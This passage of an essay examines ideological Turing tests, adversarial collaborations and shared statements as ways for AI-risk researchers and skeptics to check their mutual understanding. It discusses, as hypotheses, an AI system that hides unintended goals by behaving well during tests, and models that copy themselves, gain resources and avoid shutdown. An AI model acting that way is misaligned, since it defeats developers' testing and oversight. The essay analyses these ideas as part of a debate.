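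Caplan modeled the test on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He proposed joining a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. If the voters guessed at random, each of the six people would get about 17% of the votes, so an impostor who got no more than that would have blended in. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, but Krugman didn't accept.

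Caplan expected to win because economics students have to learn Keynesian arguments to get a doctorate but don't have to learn libertarian philosophy. By the same reasoning, safety researchers would do better than skeptics, since many machine-learning researchers have never read the safety literature.

He also thought that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still disagree with it. This rule doesn't help much with AI risk, because it counts against both positions when well-informed people on each side keep disagreeing.

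### Questions, answers and judges

Most later tests used written answers instead of a chat room. The blogger Leah Libresco, then an atheist, ran her first test, on religion, in 2011. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, she recruited 15 atheists and Christians. Each answered four questions about atheism as an atheist would and four about Christianity as a Christian would, so everyone wrote one set of answers honestly and the other while posing as an opponent. Readers then voted on which answers were honest.

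The judges must not know who wrote what. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried Caplan's challenge by writing liberal arguments on his blog, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he attributed this partly to readers being more suspicious because they knew he was a libertarian.

The organizer also has to decide who judges. Libresco picks winners using only the votes of people who hold the imitated view (*Returning to Turing Test Methodology*, 2012). Votes from the other side can also be informative, because they show what outsiders expect a believer to sound like. In Libresco's 2011 results (*Christian Round Winners*), an atheist named Peter convinced 48% of the atheist judges that he was a Christian, but only 23% of the Christian judges. He had apparently written something closer to an atheist's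 picture of Christianity than to Christianity itself.

If safety researchers imitated skeptics, the judges should be skeptics. But skeptics disagree about which premise of the AI risk argument is false. A judge who doubts that anyone will build AGI might mistake a real skeptic's answer for an imitation because its author doubts only that AI would resist shutdown. To avoid this, the organizer could name one premise and recruit skeptical writers and judges who all reject it.

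### How many judges and writers a test needs

Suppose a safety researcher imitates someone who rejects premise 3. Twenty skeptics judge a real skeptic's answer, and 14 of them call it genuine. Another 20 judge the imitation, and 11 call it genuine. The rates are 70% and 55%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between groups of judges, is

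√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 points. Two standard errors either way give a range from −15 to 45 points, so the imitator could be more convincing than the real skeptic or far less convincing. This test decides nothing. With about 80 judgments of each answer, the standard error would fall to about 7.5 points, and the same gap would reach two standard errors.

If imitators pass whenever the gap between the acceptance rates for their answers and genuine ones is not statistically significant, small tests are the easiest to pass. It would be better to choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and require evidence that the gap is smaller than that. If the true acceptance rate is 60% for both kinds of answer, this takes about 190 judgments of each kind.

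Adding judges can't make up for having too few writers. In the atheist round of Libresco's 2011 test, 1,133 atheists voted, so chance variation among judges could move each entry's result by only a few points. Yet the share of voters who called an entry atheist ranged from 25% to 94%, according to her blog on Patheos. If writers' results typically differ from the average by about 20 points, a test needs about 14 real holders of the view and 14 imitators for a 15-point gap between the two groups' averages to reach two standard errors, however many people vote.

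Judges can also give probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes. Under a logarithmic rule, a judge who gives the correct answer a probability p scores

100 × log₂(2p)

A judge who answers 50% scores 0. One who is 90% sure gains 85 points if right and loses 232 if wrong, so the rule penalizes overconfidence.

### Tests on religion and diet

In Libresco's atheist round, the three most convincing "atheists" were Christians, whom 94%, 87% and 80% of the atheist judges believed. Libresco came next with 71%. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* (2013), she explains that the questions she wrote for atheists were boring and easy to guess. Judges also relied on poor clues. One Catholic did well partly because many atheist judges thought no Christian would enjoy the webcomic *SMBC*.

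Caplan, who voted in the same test, wrote on Econlib that he took a mention of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist. He took a long discussion of the problem of evil as a sign of a fake, because he had rarely heard atheists make much of it. These clues are about how members of a group talk, which an imitator can copy without understanding their reasoning. In a test on AI risk, jargon such as "instrumental convergence" could mislead judges in the same way.

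Judges also reject honest answers. In a later run, which Libresco describes in *Sophisters, Economists, and Calculators Succeed on the Last ITT Question*, a Christian professor's imitation convinced 67% of the non-Christian judges, while one real non-Christian's answer convinced only 28%. A test therefore needs honest answers for comparison, because an imitator who convinces half the judges may be doing as well as real members of the group.

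In 2015, a member of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, ran an ideological Turing test on diet. As *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!* explains, one coin flip decided whether an entry was written from a vegetarian's or an omnivore's point of view, and another decided whether it was honest. Fifty-three judges gave probabilities for 13 entries and were right 51.1% of the time. Only eight scored above zero on a logarithmic rule, so most would have done better by answering 50% every time.

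The table compares how convincing the real and imitated answers were. The 2011 figures are averages of the results for each entry, excluding one contestant whom Libresco labeled both atheist and Christian. The 2015 figures are the average probabilities that judges gave.

| Test | Judges | Real answers | Imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism, 2011 | Atheists | 56% | 62% |
| Christianity, 2011 | Christians | 59% | 49% |
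| Christianity, 2011 | Atheists | 53% | 55% |
| Diet, 2015 | Vegetarians and omnivores | 55% | 59% |

Only the Christian judges found the real answers more convincing, as we would expect if insiders know something outsiders don't. But with six atheist and eight Christian writers, the standard errors of the 2011 gaps are about 6 to 11 points, so even this difference may be due to chance.

Real believers did better in Libresco's later Christian rounds. In 2012, the three highest scorers were all real Christians, with 88%, 86% and 85%, according to *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]*. Real Christians also took the top three places in 2013. Better questions may have made imitation harder, or the judges may have improved with practice.

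### Two larger studies

Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols tested political views on a larger scale in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (2024), using data from 2019. They asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", assigned at random, so about half had to pretend. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and earned a bonus for correctly guessing which writers were pretending. Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from fake ones.

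The researchers concluded that each side seems to understand the other about as well as it understands itself. This is uncertain because the judges were no better with statements from their own party than with those from the other, so they may not have been using an insider's knowledge at all. A statistical model identified about 70% of statements correctly, which shows that the imitations differed from the real statements even though they fooled the judges.

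Writers also couldn't predict whether readers would believe them, so an explainer's confidence in passing as a skeptic is not a reliable sign of success. Results may depend on the topic. Mastroianni mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, instead scored imitations of opponents' reasons by how much people agreed with them. They recruited 600 people in Britain from both sides of three issues: veganism, Covid-19 vaccination and Brexit. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side each writer was on, rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale. An imitation passed if people who held the imitated view rated it at least as high as the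 average for reasons written by their own side.

By this standard, about 71% of the imitations passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccination. Neither side did clearly better on any issue, even though vegans and people who refuse vaccines are minorities who presumably hear the majority's arguments often. That is some evidence against Caplan's expectation about who would win. People who said they often researched the issue or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

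The pass rates depend heavily on the standard. Non-vegans rated their own side's reasons only 4.49 out of 7 on average. The researchers rounded this to 4 and used that as the pass mark, so a vegan's imitation passed even if a non-vegan neither agreed nor disagreed with it. When they required the rater to agree, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%.

They also edited the answers before anyone rated them, changing "they" to "I" and removing insults, including a remark about "idiots" who think vaccines will make them magnetic. This made imitators harder to spot, but it also removed evidence that some writers couldn't state the opposing view without mocking it. It is also easier to get raters to agree with an answer than to convince them that its writer is genuine. For example, a skeptic might agree with "today's models make mistakes" without thinking that another skeptic wrote it.

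Neither study tested views about AI risk. As of June 2026, LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Ideological Turing Tests*, includes the diet test and Libresco's work, but none of the titles refers to a test in which skeptics and worried researchers imitated each other. Someone may have run one elsewhere. Without results, it is unclear whether researchers on either side could pass.

### Slogans and live questions

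A reader of Mastroianni's experiment objected that it wasn't really a Turing test, because anyone can write "I am a Republican" and writing a paragraph is not much harder. Most Americans hear both parties' slogans constantly and can repeat them. A judge has to ask questions, as in Caplan's chat room, to find out whether the writer knows more than the slogans.

A skeptic could quickly learn to repeat slogans from the AI risk argument, such as "any system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown." A judge could then ask, as LeCun did about the coffee robot, whether that is still true once the system has finished its task. To answer without guessing, the skeptic would have to understand the argument behind the slogan.

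Some evidence suggests that judges do better when they can ask questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024) compared judges who questioned a person or an AI system with people who only read the transcripts. The readers were less accurate and did worse than chance. The task was to tell humans from AI, not skeptics from impostors, but the result suggests that voters in an ideological Turing test should ask the questions themselves. Libresco hoped to replace essays with chat logs, which would allow follow-up questions, but most judges would still only read transcripts.

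Mastroianni pointed out that judges may not know what to ask, and that everyone might look suspicious under questioning. A live test therefore needs honest participants for comparison as much as a written one does. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 participants defend their own or the opposite side, either in a debate or in writing. They aimed to reduce hostility between opponents, so less hostility after a debate would not show that debating measures understanding better than writing does.

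### Imitating an argument or improving it

Steelmanning means answering a stronger version of an opponent's argument than the one they gave. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger calls steelmanning useful for some purposes but doesn't think it should be a standard part of most arguments, even between people who strongly disagree. He places more value on being able to pass an ideological Turing test (the "ITT" of his title).

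Zack Davis argues the opposite in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He accepts that someone who can pass as an advocate of an idea presumably understands it as an advocate does. But he thinks people usually argue to find out what is true, and for that purpose the best available argument matters more than what one opponent thinks. A reader of Bensinger's post made this point about philosophy papers, arguing that if a published argument is bad but a similar one is good, a critic who attacks only the published version may wrongly reject a true conclusion.

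Suppose a skeptic says that AI systems have no goals because nobody programs goals into them. A safety researcher has to give that reason as the skeptic would to pass as this skeptic. A researcher steelmanning the view might instead say that training may produce many separate habits and no goal. This objection to premise 2 is harder to answer, but answering it does more to show whether the premise is true. However, the skeptic may never have thought of it, and could leave the conversation still holding the original objection.

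Passing the test isn't strictly a prerequisite for steelmanning, though a commenter on Davis's post suggested it was, asking how anyone could steelman ideas they don't understand. A researcher can find a better argument for the skeptic's conclusion without knowing why the skeptic believes it, but then can't know whether the new argument keeps the point the skeptic cares about.

The distinction may matter less in conversation than in theory. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* had spent a lot of time trying to be charitable and teaching undergraduates to do the same, but had almost never used the distinction to decide what to say next. It is more useful for planning a test. An organizer who asks for "the best argument against premise 2" is asking for a steelman, and skeptical judges may call the result fake because it is better than anything they would have written. Brand and colleagues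 avoided this by asking for reasons a person might give rather than for good reasons.

### Language models as imitators

Mastroianni's writers produced their statements before ChatGPT was released, when few people could have had software do it for them. A participant answering from home can now ask a language model for a skeptic's answer and submit it without understanding it.

Live questioning by text doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 experiment, judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then picked which one was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, which served as a baseline, 21% of the time. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-4.5 could pass as a believer in a particular view, but a judge who can't tell that the writer is a machine is unlikely to notice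 when a participant relies on one.

Judges who know the imitated side well may not be much better at spotting imitations. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the political columnist Hanania asked readers to tell his opinion pieces from AI-written ones. Readers who knew his work were no more likely to be right, but those who felt confident were. In Mastroianni's study, confidence was unrelated to accuracy. AI-written text may therefore contain clues that some people notice, even if those clues are not about the author's views.

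Organizers might also want to use a language model as a judge, because skeptical researchers are hard to recruit. In May 2024, Mastroianni and his colleagues gave ChatGPT 48 of their statements. Like people, it called too many of them real, and its bias was stronger. Newer models may do better, but an organizer would first need to test them on answers whose authors are known.

None of these experiments had a model write as an AI risk skeptic or as a worried researcher, but a written test that people take at home is now weak evidence of what they understand. Honest participants can also use a model to polish their answers, which makes it harder for judges to tell real answers from imitated ones. Supervising the writing or asking the questions face to face would prevent most of this. The organizer could also mix in some answers written entirely by a model. If skeptics accept those as often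 as they accept each other's, a person could pass the written part without understanding the skeptics' view, so the organizer should score only the answers to live questions.

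## Explaining to a skeptic and imitating one: what each check shows

A safety researcher who passes for a skeptic under live questioning shows that they know how skeptics reason. This doesn't test whether their own argument for AI risk is coherent, because they don't have to present it. Explaining the argument to a skeptic does, as Hobbhahn and Gates learned when listeners' questions exposed gaps in their own knowledge. But a researcher can answer every question well and still be wrong about why the skeptic disagrees.

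| | Explaining the argument to a skeptic | Imitating a skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must produce | The premises, the reason each supports the next, and answers to questions about them | A skeptic's reasons for rejecting a premise, and answers to questions as that skeptic would give them |
| Who judges | The listener, and the explainer, who decides whether an objection exposed a gap | Skeptics who don't know which answers are genuine |
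| Errors it catches | Missing premises, undefined terms, steps the explainer can't defend | Caricatures, and reasons that no skeptic holds |
| Errors it misses | False beliefs about why the listener disagrees, and assumptions that both people share | Gaps in the person's own argument |
| How to pass without understanding | Memorize replies, rely on jargon, or choose listeners who don't press | Copy slogans and style, or use a language model |

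Skeptics are the best judges of what skeptics think, so someone who imitates one and fails to convince them has little basis for disputing their verdict. They have no such authority over whether the AI risk argument is sound, so an explainer can't treat a listener's satisfaction or doubt as proof either way.

### Passing one check and failing the other

Suppose an explainer has a good answer to every question about the five premises and believes that skeptics just haven't read the literature. Each conversation will seem to confirm this, because the listener asks something, the explainer answers, and the listener has no immediate reply. The explainer never has to say what the listener believes. If an organizer asked this explainer to write as a skeptic, the answer might be little more than "I haven't seen any good arguments for this", and real skeptics would notice that it left out their reasons.

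A public exchange in 2025 shows how a capable advocate can miss what the other side considers important. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and predicts gradual change. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *Profoundly Abnormal* says the biggest disagreement is whether AI will enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years.

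Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander had identified cruxes (questions whose answers would change a person's view) quite different from their own. They think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the system, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. Evidence that self-improvement is near therefore wouldn't weaken their main reason for their view, but it would still matter somewhat, since they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

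Alexander may have understood all this and thought the skeptics were wrong to treat self-improvement as secondary. His rebuttal doesn't show whether he understood their view, because someone writing a rebuttal can argue about whatever seems most important. Imitating a skeptic would test this, because he would have to give their reason for caring less about self-improvement.

A researcher may instead imitate skeptics fluently but have a gap in their own second premise. They can write a convincing answer as someone who thinks training produces many separate habits and no goal. But when asked for their own view, they say that developers will reward a system for profit, so it will want profit. They have skipped the step from reward to goal, which Turner criticized. Writing the skeptic's answer might lead them to notice the gap, but the test doesn't require it, and the judges only decide whether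 the answer sounds like a skeptic's.

### "We would test it first"

Skeptics often say that developers would test a dangerous system and fix it before release. An explainer might reply that a system with unintended goals could recognize the test and behave well until it was over. The skeptic can then ask why developers wouldn't already have caught an earlier, clumsier system trying the same thing.

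To answer, the explainer needs another premise, either that systems will learn to hide misbehavior before developers learn to detect it, or that what developers learn from catching weak systems won't work on stronger ones. An explainer who knew only the story of the deceptive system may never have stated either premise, and now has to defend one or become less confident in premise 4.

Suppose the same explainer has to imitate the skeptic and writes, "Companies test their products, so AI will be safe." A judge asks what happens if the system behaves well only during the test. Someone who knows only the slogan will probably say that the tests will get better, or give up the position.

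A real skeptic, under the alias Dean, gave a fuller answer in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought skeptical and concerned people together for eight weeks. Dean argued that systems short of superintelligence would be bad at deceiving people and that people would detect them. He added that deception uses resources and complicates a system's behavior, so a deceptive system is less likely to perform as well as an honest one. On this view, developers catch deception early, and training tends to select against it.

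At the end of the project, the concerned participants listed the skeptics' best arguments. One wrote that dangers will become apparent before they reach critical levels, and another that people will have time for trial and error. Both had the skeptics' conclusion right, but neither gave Dean's reason, which is the burden that deception places on a system. Their answers were short, so they may have known the reason and left it out. A follow-up question would have shown whether they knew it. It would also have helped them with their own argument, because anyone who expects deceptive systems has to explain why training would produce them despite that burden.

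### False success in explaining

Listeners may let a weak step pass because they are polite, tired or unsure of themselves. Suppose every listener notices the same gap, but each has a 20% chance of mentioning it. The chance that five listeners in a row say nothing is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the explainer is a famous professor talking to students, each student's chance of speaking up might be 5%, which raises the chance of five silent conversations to 77%. The professor then learns almost nothing from the absence of objections. When the skeptic is the senior person, the explainer may abandon a sound step out of deference.

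An explainer can also skip a gap in the argument without meaning to. If they answer each doubt with a prepared reply and then move on to the next premise, the listener never gets to ask how the two premises connect. Letting the listener choose which step to discuss, and for how long, gives the explainer less control over what gets examined.

An explanation can change someone's mind without being sound. At the Harvard event in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of existential risk afterward was 70%. The questions covered the probability of catastrophe, attendees' confidence in their estimates and the priority they gave the issue, so an attendee who accepted a faulty step could have given the same answers as one who understood a sound one.

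Whether the same argument persuades people may also depend on who they think is making it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants debated either another person or an AI system. Those who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward the opponent's position. This is only a correlation, and people who had been persuaded may have preferred to think a machine had done it.

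An explainer learns more by asking the listener to explain the disputed step and say what evidence would count against it than by asking whether they agree.

### When the skeptic is wrong

An explainer who revises the argument after every objection can make it worse. Suppose a skeptic says that an AI system can't resist shutdown because nobody gave it a survival instinct. The explainer might respond by adding a premise that advanced systems will develop one. The argument would then depend unnecessarily on a doubtful claim, since premise 3 is about a system that avoids shutdown to finish its task. The right response is to explain premise 3 again without changing it.

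Published objections can fail to address an argument's premises too, as the Distraction Argument does. An explainer who assumes every objection reveals a flaw in the argument will fill it with qualifications that respond to other people's mistakes.

Explainers are too ready to decide that the skeptic is mistaken. Neither expertise nor a good forecasting record settles in advance who is right. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters, predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their predictions on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters had been much less worried about AI than the specialists. Since these were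 short-term questions on several subjects, the result doesn't show who is right about AI by 2100, but it gives neither group a reason to presume that the other is mistaken.

When explainers leave the argument unchanged, they should therefore write down why, in enough detail for the skeptic to dispute it. For example, they could write that the skeptic assumed resisting shutdown requires a survival instinct, which the skeptic can confirm or deny. Writing only that the skeptic misunderstood instrumental convergence would be too vague.

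### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out where they disagree and what evidence would change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group had 11 people, made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of the concerned group.

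The skeptics first read the *Most Important Century* series by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this century decisive. Members of the two groups then debated on a forum and held calls in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator. In each call, they were supposed to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

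| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first answer) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final answer) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
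| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One reader objected to the emphasis on extinction, which they considered perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. But the definition can't explain the whole gap between the groups, because they also disagreed widely about how likely it was that 60% of humanity would die.

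The first row shows that the two groups agreed on premise 1 under that definition. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. An explainer who spent an hour arguing that powerful AI is coming would have been telling these skeptics something they already believed.

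The estimates barely converged, and the debate didn't cause all of the changes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the reaction of politicians and the public to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. Opponents who collaborate may often change their views little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and about 41% gave more complicated answers.

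The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. To see how a crux works, suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25% probability and a certain event a 20% probability. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise the estimate to 29.7%, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

By the same logic, a skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later exceed 1%. So even a skeptic who is very open to evidence should expect most of it to barely change their estimate.

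One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. Some concerned participants would become less worried if METR found these abilities, because governments might respond and the finding would show that testing works. An explainer who expects an alarming demonstration to make everyone more worried could be wrong even about people who share their concern.

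### Could they state each other's reasons?

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that each group could summarize the other's arguments well and that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. Their lists mostly support this. Both groups said the skeptics believed that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for AI risk is too theoretical, and that people will probably be able to control dangerous AI.

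The skeptics' own list included two further arguments: that nobody has shown AI systems will want to harm people on a large scale, and that 2100 is too soon for AI to cause extinction. Neither was a heading in the concerned group's version, although one member mentioned that an AI system might see no point in killing everybody. The skeptics' summary of the concerned side also left out an argument. A concerned participant had argued that *survival* requires many things to go right, which reverses the skeptics' first argument, but the summary instead emphasized that powerful, poorly understood technology is inherently risky.

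These omissions prove little, since the researchers asked for only three arguments from each side. But the matches aren't strong evidence of deep understanding. The researchers judged the summaries themselves, knowing who had written them. They did not directly ask participants whether the other group understood their arguments, though some participants said unprompted that it didn't. After weeks of discussion, people could also have remembered an opponent's phrases without being able to defend them. A blind test with follow-up questions would have been harder to pass.

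Still, the study seriously challenges the idea that skeptics just need to hear the case. These skeptics had read the case, questioned its defenders for weeks and summarized most of it correctly, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. But most of them were professional or practiced forecasters, and machine-learning researchers might have raised more technical objections or changed their estimates more.

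### Writing down common ground

Opponents can also agree on a text. In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen (another co-author of *AI 2027*) and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the resulting paper, sets out eleven points of agreement and notes many of the disputes that remain within them.

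| Subject | What both sides accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI, able to do virtually everything people can at least as well as top humans | It probably won't arrive before 2029, and it would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade | Whether it is likely within a decade, and whether developers can build it without long experience in the real world |
| Test scores | AI will soon reach expert level on most existing benchmarks, but its practical usefulness will lag behind | How large the gap is |
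| Alignment | It is unsolved, and evaluations will often miss misaligned behavior | Whether other controls will still work on superhuman systems |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation will cause an explosion in capability or run into outside limits |

Given the row on alignment, an imitator of Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong to have them say "we would test it first", because they agree that evaluations often miss the problem. In their newsletter, they argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't even seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* accepts such controls for weaker systems but expects them to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The disagreement about premise 4 is therefore about control, so better evidence that systems can fool their tests would do little to resolve it.

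A joint text is better than a pair of rebuttals because each side can correct false descriptions before publication. Koçak and colleagues found another reason to expect that the two sides agree more than they appear to. When their language models paired podcast guests' optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the conclusions in 18% of the pairs did not contradict each other. But the models can't ask a guest to clarify or concede a point, as Carlini could.

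People can also approve the same sentence while meaning different things by it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, while *AI 2027* forecasts that automated research will produce strong AGI quickly. The statement records this difference, but other shared terms may hide similar ones. Someone can also sign an accurate list of disputes without being able to say why their opponents hold the other view, and an imitation would test whether they can.

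### Combining the checks

The following procedure combines the three approaches. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

1. The explainer writes out the argument in numbered premises, with definitions and the reason each premise supports the next. Separately, the skeptic writes down which premise they reject and why.
2. Before reading the skeptic's answer, the explainer writes an answer as someone who rejects that premise, then answers live questions in the same role. Other skeptics who reject the premise question them both without knowing which is which, and note any reasons that seem wrong or missing.
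3. The skeptic questions the explainer about the original argument and decides which steps to discuss. A third person records every claim that the explainer adds along the way.
4. The two go through the added claims and mark each as shared, disputed or unnecessary. If the explainer thinks an objection was a mistake, they write down the mistake and the skeptic replies.
5. Both name an observation that would change their probability for the disputed premise, say by how much, and list the excuses they might make if the result went against them.
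6. A week later, the explainer writes the argument again. Someone who wasn't present checks whether it now includes the necessary claims. Nobody scores the explainer on whether the skeptic changed their mind.

The fifth step has a precedent in CRUX, a Princeton project that evaluates AI agents. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the CRUX researchers recorded their predictions before agents attempted open-ended research. R&D World reports that two-thirds of those surveyed said in advance that a failure might be due to limitations of the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Because they had named this explanation beforehand, the researchers could check it, and they reran one experiment with different software and another model.

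An organizer could test whether the whole procedure helps by randomly assigning some explainers to it and having the rest spend the same time in ordinary conversation with a skeptic. Independent readers who don't know which group each explainer was in would then count the missing premises in everyone's rewritten arguments, and new skeptics would judge everyone's imitations.
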